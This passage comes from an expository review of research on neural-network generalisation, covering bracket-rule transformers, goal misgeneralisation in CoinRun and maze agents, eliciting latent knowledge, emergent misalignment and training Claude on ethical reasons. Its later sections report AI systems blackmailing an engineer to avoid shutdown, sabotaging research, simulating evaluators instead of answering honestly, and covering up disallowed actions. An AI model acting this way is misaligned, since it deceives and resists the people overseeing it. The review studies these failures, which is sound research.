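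The first-symbol cluster contained 18 networks, all with one layer and no weight decay. Many other one-layer networks seemed to pass through a similar phase during training before they settled on the counting rule. Li and colleagues suspect that the networks learn the first-symbol rule early and later suppress it on familiar strings, without removing the part that computes it. Weight decay may remove that part, since every one-layer network trained with it ended up counting. If so, a network can retain a suppressed rule that tests on familiar inputs don't reveal but that determines its output when the inputs change.

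No one-layer network learned to nest, two-layer networks mostly leaned towards nesting, and three-layer networks varied widely. Weight decay favoured counting in networks with one or three layers and nesting in those with two, so it didn't push every network towards the same "simplest" rule. The number of heads made no significant difference. In some cases, changing only the random choice of starting weights or example order altered a network's accuracy on unfamiliar strings by more than 90 percentage points.

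Li and colleagues conclude that networks tend to adopt one rule or another rather than fall along a continuum. The counting cluster fits this description well, since 66 networks accepted every unfamiliar string. The nesting cluster is looser, with only 28 networks rejecting at least 90% of the unfamiliar strings and only three rejecting them all.

### What the attention patterns revealed

The researchers next looked for signs of each network's rule in how it processed familiar strings. They call a position a violation if closing brackets outnumber opening ones up to that point. In `())(`, the running count of opening brackets minus closing brackets is 1, 0, −1, 0, so the third position is a violation. Some attention heads consistently gave more attention to violations than to other positions, or consistently gave less. The researchers called a head hierarchical if it separated the two on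 at least 80% of the relevant familiar strings.

Among the two- and three-layer networks, 96% of those with a hierarchical head rejected more than half of the unfamiliar strings, as the nesting rule requires. However, 32% of the networks that rejected more than half had no such head. Some networks may follow the nesting rule without a visible attention pattern, because earlier work had shown that a transformer can check brackets while attending equally to every position.

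Depth and weight decay also predict the rule, so the heads might have added nothing. To check, Li and colleagues made predictions for networks they had held back, and compared three sources of information. The scores are AUROCs for whether a network belongs to the nesting cluster:

| Information used | Networks held back at random | Training settings held back |
|---|---|---|
| Depth, number of heads and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |
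| Presence of a hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five statistics about attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |

Knowing a network's settings was enough to predict its behavior on unfamiliar inputs if other networks with the same settings were available. Knowing the settings was almost useless when they were new to the predictor, but the attention patterns still helped. Engineers are more likely to face new settings, because a new model usually differs from earlier ones in many ways.

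In ablation tests, only some of the hierarchical heads seemed to carry out the nesting rule, although all of them had looked as if they did. The researchers removed the heads' attention patterns by making every head attend equally to all positions. Networks whose hierarchical heads always favoured violations then became worse at nesting, but networks with sign-matching heads became better at it. A sign-matching head is a hierarchical head that favours violations if the whole string has too many closing brackets, and favours the other positions if it doesn't.

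This reversal appeared when the researchers sorted heads by their behaviour on unfamiliar strings. When they sorted heads by their behaviour on familiar strings instead, ablating either kind tended to lower nesting accuracy. The results differ partly because some heads behaved differently on the two sets of strings. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings consistently favoured violations on unfamiliar ones.

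Ablation tests on familiar strings would have given little warning of this, because the ablations barely changed accuracy. Li and colleagues suggest that networks have backup mechanisms that work on familiar inputs but fail when the inputs change. If so, a component may be important on unfamiliar inputs even if removing it has little effect on familiar ones.

### Turning statements into questions

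To test whether the result was specific to brackets, Li and colleagues examined 79 larger transformers trained to turn English statements into questions. For example, "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" becomes "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" In training, moving the first auxiliary verb always gave the same result as moving the main clause's auxiliary. The two rules give different results for "My dog who doesn't sing does dance". Moving the first auxiliary gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?", while moving the main clause's auxiliary gives the correct "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?"

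Here the sign was a head in the first three layers that gave substantial attention to the main auxiliary on familiar sentences. Of the 59 networks that had one, 76% mostly used the main-clause rule on the unfamiliar sentences. The published figures imply that 8 of the 20 networks without such a head did the same, for a total of about 53 of 79 (67%). The sign is therefore informative but far from decisive, with an AUROC of 0.76 in predictions for held-out networks. Removing the heads left accuracy almost unchanged on both familiar and unfamiliar sentences, so the reversal seen with brackets didn't recur.

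### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Huang and colleagues found that the best predictors were features the model used. Li and colleagues found some good predictors that the networks apparently didn't need and others that hindered the networks. These results are compatible because the two groups predicted different things from different evidence.

Huang and colleagues test whether one network's activations on a question can predict whether it answers that question correctly. A feature that merely accompanies correct answers on familiar questions may stop doing so when the wording changes, whereas a broken step in the network's procedure can directly cause a wrong answer.

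Li and colleagues compare many networks and ask which rule each has learned, using activations only from familiar inputs. If the training conditions that lead a network to nest also tend to produce a certain kind of head, that head is a useful sign of nesting even if it doesn't contribute to it. Geneticists similarly link red hair with differences in how people respond to painkillers, though changing someone's hair colour wouldn't change their response.

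A sign of this kind is reliable only if the new network resembles those in which researchers found it. Finding one also requires many networks with known behaviour, and a company that trains one very large model can't easily train hundreds of others for comparison. Matching a network to a known procedure requires only that network, but researchers have to discover the procedure first, and more than one procedure may match the network.

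### The true mechanism or a useful prediction?

This reflects an old disagreement in the philosophy of science. Realists think successful theories describe real things, such as quarks, and that science should find out what is really there. Instrumentalists think a theory's job is to predict observations, which it can do well whether or not its concepts correspond to anything real. A realist about networks wants to find the mechanism that produces the answers, which is also what Davies's account of tacit knowledge requires. An instrumentalist is satisfied with any description that predicts the answers reliably.

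Li and colleagues take the instrumentalist side. They treat the claim "this network represents nesting" as part of a model of the network's behaviour and judge it by its predictions for new strings, so they don't have to decide which of thousands of matching explanations is true. Méloux and colleagues consider a similar position. They compare rival explanations of a network to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which use different basic quantities but predict the same motions.

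The comparison is limited because the two formulations agree about every motion, whereas two explanations of a network may agree on familiar inputs and differ on others. If they differ, an instrumentalist has as much reason as a realist to find out which is right. A realist can add that knowing the mechanism gives a reason to expect a pattern to continue, which a correlation alone does not. The heads that changed their behaviour on unfamiliar strings are a problem for both sides, since even a true description of a mechanism on familiar inputs may not hold on unfamiliar ones.

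The studies therefore give the realist's methods some support by the instrumentalist's standard. In Huang and colleagues' tests, causal knowledge usually gave better predictions after a shift. But researchers already had at least a partial account of the procedure for those tasks, and the bracket experiments show that good prediction sometimes doesn't require such an account.

### Larger networks and less familiar tasks

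Counterfactual simulation was least useful on tasks whose procedure researchers knew little about. For exam questions, the only shared structure they could use was the multiple-choice format, since a question about international law and one about algebra require different reasoning. On familiar exam questions, the model's own confidence predicted correct answers slightly better than counterfactual simulation did (0.810 against 0.785). Counterfactual simulation did improve predictions on distracting text, but only slightly. Huang and colleagues also tested models of up to 70 billion parameters on factual recall, but only to show that confidence scores didn't become much more predictive as models grew.

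Li and colleagues expect their approach to be harder to apply to large models, where individual attention heads matter less and nobody has a list of the rules a model might have learned. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) use the geometry of a network's representations instead of its procedures or heads. They compare this to using cholesterol to predict heart disease before anyone understood the biology.

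They studied image networks, in which the pictures of each class form a cloud of points in the last layer before the answer. The theory they use relates the shape of these clouds to how easily a linear classifier can separate them:

N = P·D / (Ψ·(1 + 1/R²))

N is the number of randomly chosen dimensions needed to keep P classes separable about half the time. D is the clouds' effective dimension, R is their effective radius, and Ψ, called utility, is low when a network has compressed the clouds more than it needs to. Halving D halves N if nothing else changes, so lower-dimensional clouds make the familiar task easier.

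Chou and colleagues trained many networks to classify pictures into ten classes, with test accuracies between 88% and 95%. They froze each network and trained a new last layer to recognise classes that weren't in its original training data. Networks with flatter clouds (low D and Ψ) on the original pictures did worse on the new classes. The researchers suggest that these networks rely on too few features and have discarded variation that the original task didn't need but other tasks do.

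They then applied the same measures to 20 publicly available network designs, each released with an older and a newer set of weights. The newer weights always had higher accuracy on ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs used to train them. For 14 designs, the two measures gave the same prediction about which set should transfer better, and for 13 of those it was the older set. Across nine new datasets, this gave 126 predictions, of which 92 (73%) were correct. Choosing the weights with higher ImageNet accuracy was right only 37% of the time. That figure seems to cover all 20 designs, but on the 14 alone the rule is right for about a third of the comparisons.

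This goes well beyond brackets, since people use these networks and their makers trained them in very different ways. But for two large vision transformers, the measures were right in only 5 of 18 comparisons. The test also measures how useful a network's features are for a new classifier, not whether the network's original answers follow the intended rule.

The measures didn't help with every kind of shift either. When Chou and colleagues kept the original classes but blurred, brightened or added noise to the pictures, accuracy on clean pictures was the best predictor, though not always reliable. A high effective dimension also isn't a good sign in itself, because untrained networks have very high dimensions and generalise badly. An engineer could use these measures to choose between trained networks of similar accuracy for a task with new classes, but would need a different test for how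 well they handle blurred or noisy pictures.

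## Do agents and assistants learn the goals they were trained on?

A classifier that has learned the wrong rule gives wrong labels, but an agent chooses one action after another, so it may skilfully carry out a long plan that nobody wanted. Engineers often train agents by reinforcement learning, in which they write a reward function to score what happens, and the training procedure makes actions that lead to higher scores more likely. The intended rule is then a goal, such as collecting a coin, but an agent pursuing a different goal can also get the highest score in every training situation.

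### Running past the coin

Goal misgeneralisation means that an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the intended one. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations and distinguished it from two other failures. In the first, the agent loses its competence and gets stuck or walks into obstacles. In the second, the reward function is badly written, so the agent can score highly by doing something its makers dislike. In goal misgeneralisation the reward function is correct, but the agent scores poorly on it in the new situation despite its skill.

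CoinRun is a simple platform game in which the agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on varied levels that always had the coin at the right-hand end, then moved it to random places. The agents still dodged the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. "Get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward throughout training, but they require different behavior when the coin is in the middle of a level.

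Placing coins randomly in just 2% of the training levels made the agents miss far fewer coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that agents trained with coins placed anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level later collected coins placed anywhere in the level.

Langosco and colleagues trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always in the top right corner. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse still went to that corner. They then let the cheese appear in a larger and larger region around the corner during training, but the mouse continued to rely on location until the region was quite large.

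In another maze, the reward was a yellow diagonal line. When the researchers then offered the agent a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time. This counts as a failure only if they had meant it to collect lines rather than yellow things, and the training levels were consistent with either goal.

To say that an agent pursues the wrong goal, researchers need evidence that it pursues a goal at all. Langosco and colleagues compared a goal-directed explanation of a path through a small grid, in which something was heading for one of the squares, with one in which an arbitrary table assigned a move to each position. The goal-directed explanation had a probability of 0.9999 for a path that led efficiently to the goal's old location, but 0.07 for a path that got stuck after they moved the starting point. The calculation depends on how likely each goal was to begin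 with, and it quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

The CoinRun agent also learned two different wrong goals. Its training method uses an actor, which picks the actions, and a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow. The critic's estimates were high near the end of a level whether or not a coin was visible. When the researchers made the end wall passable, the estimate peaked just before the wall, but the agent ran through the wall all 114 times it got there. The critic had learned to predict high reward for reaching the wall, while the actor had learned to go right, so anyone who inferred the agent's goal from the critic would have mispredicted its behaviour.

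### Inside the maze network

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, examined a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to steer a mouse through mazes with cheese in the top right 5×5 squares. They collected about 5,000 mazes in which the cheese lay outside that region and the path forked, with one branch leading to the cheese and the other to the corner. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so "go to the corner" is a poor description of what the network had learned. Three distances, including the distance from the fork to the cheese, predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the mouse would reach it. The mouse was more likely to reach cheese that was close in a straight line, even after they controlled for the length of the path.

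They then looked for activations that tracked the cheese's position. A layer about halfway through the network computes 128 grids of 16×16 activations, called channels. In 11 of them, the activations were high at the grid point corresponding to the cheese's position. The researchers replaced these 11 channels with the same channels from another maze. The mouse's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mainly through the cheese's position, though they seem to carry some other information too.

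Changing just one of 32,768 activations often made the mouse ignore the real cheese and go to the place corresponding to that activation. The edit worked less well for places far from the route to the top right corner. Moving the cheese itself had a stronger effect than editing all 11 channels, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese.

The network thus has a feature for the intended goal and uses it, but how much the feature affects the mouse's behaviour depends on the maze. An engineer who had looked only at the cheese channels might have expected the mouse to go to the cheese in every maze, and behavioural experiments were needed to show when it doesn't.

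### Training on the levels of greatest regret

In CoinRun, it was enough for 2% of training levels to be unusual. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) works out when a small share might not be enough. A proxy goal is one that mostly rewards the same behaviour as the true goal. A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy (way of choosing actions) that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the true goal. It is *distinguishing* if some policy that is best for the proxy goal scores more than C below the best possible score on the true goal. The paper considers a shift in which distinguishing levels make up a small share α of levels in training and a larger share β afterwards.

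Suppose 99 of 100 training mazes have cheese in the corner, and reaching the cheese scores 1. A mouse that always goes to the corner averages 0.99. Real training never finds the exact optimum, so it may well stop at this policy. The first theorem assumes that total scores lie between 0 and 1, and that training may return any policy whose average score is within ε of the best. If α is no larger than ε, one of these policies is, after the shift, optimal for the proxy goal but more than β·C short of the best true score. With α = 0.01, ε = 0.02, β = 0.9 and C = 0.5, the shortfall is more than 0.45. The theorem shows that this outcome is possible, but not how likely it is.

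Their remedy is to train on the levels where the policy does worst compared with what it could have achieved. For a policy π and a level θ,

regret(π, θ) = (best possible score in θ) − (score of π in θ)

The corner-seeking mouse has a regret of 0 in the 99 mazes with cheese in the corner and a regret of 1 in the remaining maze. An adversary that selects levels with high regret will therefore keep picking that maze until the mouse learns to go to the cheese, even if nobody guessed the proxy goal beforehand. Selecting the levels with the lowest scores would be less useful because it would favour mazes where no mouse could reach the cheese, and regret in those mazes is 0.

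Under the second theorem, a policy that comes within ε of minimising the worst-case regret scores within ε of the best possible after any shift to other levels in the same collection. The theorem assumes that the policy observes the whole level, so some policy acts optimally in every level and has zero regret. A policy within ε of that has a regret of at most ε in each level, and so in any mixture of levels. The guarantee is weaker if the policy observes only part of the level or the adversary is imperfect.

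The theorem also requires that engineers can train on the distinguishing levels and that the reward is correct on them. In practice, the adversary has to find these levels and estimate the regret.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in three grid worlds. In one maze, where the cheese was usually in the corner, ordinary training on randomly drawn levels produced corner-seeking mice until about 10% of the levels were distinguishing ones, with the cheese elsewhere. All the regret-based methods avoided this when 1% of levels were distinguishing, and some did so with a smaller share. The most flexible method also created similar levels by making small edits to high-regret ones. When the researchers gave it the exact best possible score for each level, it worked in all three worlds at every non-zero share of distinguishing levels they tried, down to one in 100,000.

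Without those exact scores, the same method failed badly and did worse than ordinary training in a game based on one by Langosco and colleagues. In this game, the mouse collects keys and uses them to open chests, and only chests earn points. Most training levels had more chests than keys, so collecting every key was sensible, but the distinguishing levels had more keys than the mouse could use. The method estimated the best possible score on a level from the highest score the mouse had ever achieved there. The mouse rarely did well by chance on levels with few chests, so the estimates were too low and the adversary neglected the distinguishing levels.

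If none of the initial training levels were distinguishing, the adversary had to create any distinguishing levels it used by editing. When its edits could do this, the method still prevented goal misgeneralisation.

### When nobody can score the answer

A simple program can check whether a mouse has reached the cheese in any maze. Engineers don't always have such a check for the inputs that matter, but letting an agent learn from those inputs without a score can still help. The paper *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that kept learning in levels of the game of the same name where the coin had been moved. It received no reward information in those levels, but still learned to pursue the coin. Someone still had to know where the coin was to tell that the agent had succeeded.

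Suppose an assistant has to say whether code is correct. An engineer labels the training examples, which are all simple enough for him to label without mistakes. The assistant could learn to report whether the code is correct, or to report what the engineer would say. Both rules fit every label. They differ on code with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to notice, so he can't add such code to the training set with the right label.

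Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu named this problem *eliciting latent knowledge* in 2021. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, give it a formal treatment. A fact is latent for the developers if they can't observe it directly, so their feedback can't depend on it directly either. An answer y to a question about a fact Y is *truthful* if Y = y. It is *honest* if y is the most probable answer by the model's own lights:

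Pr(Y = y | what the model observes) ≥ Pr(Y = y′ | what the model observes) for every other answer y′

When a model is capable enough and in a position to know the answer, its honest answers are also true. Developers may therefore be tempted to reward true answers in training and hope the model will be honest in every situation.

Friedl and colleagues show why training may fail to produce an honest agent. They consider *robustly capable* agents, which do as well as possible by the training reward whatever changes in their environment. For example, a weather reporter that learns its wind gauge has jammed at zero would stop repeating the reading and work out the wind from its other measurements. If the people who evaluate such agents make mistakes in training that the agents can learn to predict, every robustly capable agent will reproduce those mistakes, because doing so earns the most reward.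 Friedl and colleagues call an agent that does this an evaluation simulator. If the evaluators make no mistakes in training but would make some later, the simulator and the honest agent do equally well. A training strategy that doesn't favor one robustly capable agent over another may then produce the simulator.

The proof assumes that the developers and the model describe the world with the same variables, that the model isn't mistaken about what it observes, and that each question is about the value of one variable. Assuming shared variables probably makes the problem seem easier than it is. If a model's concepts don't match the developers', it may be unclear what would count as an honest answer to their question.

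The theorem depends mainly on the assumption that the training procedure has no preference between two rules that agree on all the training data, and so can return either. Real training has an inductive bias, which might favour honesty. Simulating the engineer may be harder to learn, because it requires a model of his blind spots as well as an understanding of the code. But a language model has already learned a great deal about what people believe, including their mistakes, so it might need to learn little more to simulate him. The theorem doesn't establish whether honesty or simulation is more likely.

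It also leaves room for feedback that depends on more than the model's answers. Developers can sometimes make a latent fact observable, as Johann Galle did for Neptune in 1846 when he pointed a telescope where astronomers had calculated it would be. They might also reward a model based on what its activations show it believes, an approach Friedl and colleagues suggest exploring. This would require a reliable way to read beliefs, and most of the lie-detection probes described earlier tracked something else when the prompts changed.

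### From insecure code to general malice

Experiments on language models give some evidence about which rule a network learns when a narrow one and a broad one both fit its training data. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned the language model GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw the user hadn't asked for. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, about 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers were harmful or hostile to people, and some said AI should enslave humanity. The original model gave no such answers.

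The examples fit both "write insecure code" and "harm the user when you can". In a comparison dataset, the users said they needed insecure code for a computer security class. This prevented the wider misbehaviour, although the answers contained the same kind of code. The misbehaviour apparently depended on the malice that the original examples implied. Even the model trained on those examples gave mostly ordinary answers, so it hadn't adopted one consistent goal the way the CoinRun agent had.

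In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (2026), Anna Soligo and colleagues investigated why a model trained on harmful data about one subject, such as bad medical advice, also gives harmful answers on others. When they added a penalty for changing the model's answers on other subjects, it learned to give bad advice about medicine and little else. The model could therefore learn the narrow rule, but it learned the broader one when training didn't include the penalty.

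Each rule corresponded to a direction in the model's activations, so the researchers could compare them. The general direction reached a lower loss on the training examples and held up better when they perturbed it. It also had more influence on the model's predictions for ordinary pretraining-style text. A plausible explanation is that pretraining had already given the model a strong general feature for malicious behaviour, and strengthening it took a smaller change than building a feature specific to medicine. The two-weight network described earlier learned its shortcut for a similar reason, since a small change to the weight on the larger input was enough to fit the data.

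Other work on activations supports this. Soligo and colleagues had earlier found that models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets developed similar directions, and that removing a direction found in one model also reduced misbehaviour in others. Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) applied sparse autoencoders to GPT-4o and found a feature that was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Pushing the activations along this feature produced misaligned answers, while pushing them the other way reduced such answers. These interventions show that the models use the feature. They also help explain why training on code affected conversations about other things, which the behaviour alone did not explain.

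### Training on reasons instead of cases

If bad behaviour can spread from narrow examples, good behaviour might too. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied fictional dilemmas in which Anthropic's Claude models had sometimes taken seriously harmful actions, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. They mostly used Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, which were no longer Anthropic's newest models.

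Their obvious first attempt was to train Claude Sonnet 4 on thousands of similar dilemmas in which an assistant behaved well. This helped surprisingly little. Responses that explained the ethical reasons for the choice worked much better, and so did a far smaller set of conversations in which a *user* faced a dilemma and the assistant gave careful advice. The table shows how often the model took the harmful action, averaged over tests involving blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime:

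| Further training | Amount of text (tokens) | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour with reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same, with reasons | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The models in the last two rows had equally good results, but they differed in separate automated audits of their behaviour. Training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour in the audits, while the model trained on advice had the best overall score. Including reasons in the training data can't fully explain this difference, because the larger set of dilemmas included them too. A model trained on cases that resemble the test may learn how to behave in that kind of story. After such training, a low test score is weak evidence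 of how the model behaves in other situations.

The rate of harmful actions depended heavily on the quality of the advice. In the last step of preparing the advice, Claude rewrote each response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. When the researchers skipped this step, the rate rose to 19%.

They also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. In one experiment this reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail or the other test dilemmas. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues think that where safety training has gaps, a model falls back on what it learned about how AIs act from pretraining text, including science fiction. In line with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often in one test when the AI in the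 scenario had a name other than Claude.

Training aimed directly at a test can still carry over to other settings. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents devised training methods to reduce ten failures, including deception and sycophancy, as measured by public benchmarks. The best methods also improved results on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. The agents had to improve scores on several benchmarks at once while largely preserving the model's general abilities, which may have ruled out some narrower solutions. But public benchmarks only cover failures that people already know how to measure.

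More recent news from inside Anthropic is less encouraging. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (December 2026) reported that Claude and other AI systems had directed cyber exploits at real people and systems, and had tried to cover up disallowed actions. These incidents don't show how far any one kind of training carries over to new situations, but they are a reason not to treat good results on a few dilemmas and a set of audits as proof of good behaviour elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues themselves say they can't rule out harmful actions in situations their tests don't cover.

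Kutasov and colleagues measured only what the models did and said, so their results can't show whether training on advice strengthened one general feature, as training on insecure code seems to have done, or many separate habits that happened to cover what the audits tested. They also noticed that, after training on the constitution, models described their own beliefs differently when asked about "you" than when asked about "Claude", a sign that the models hadn't fully learned the lesson.

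Tests of behaviour and written reasoning may also become less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. This is one reason his team now focuses on using activations to detect misaligned behaviour and trace its causes. Mini and colleagues could recognise the cheese channels because they knew where the cheese was in every maze. Researchers have no comparable record of honesty or goodwill to check a language model's features against, so they have to rely on examples that people have judged.
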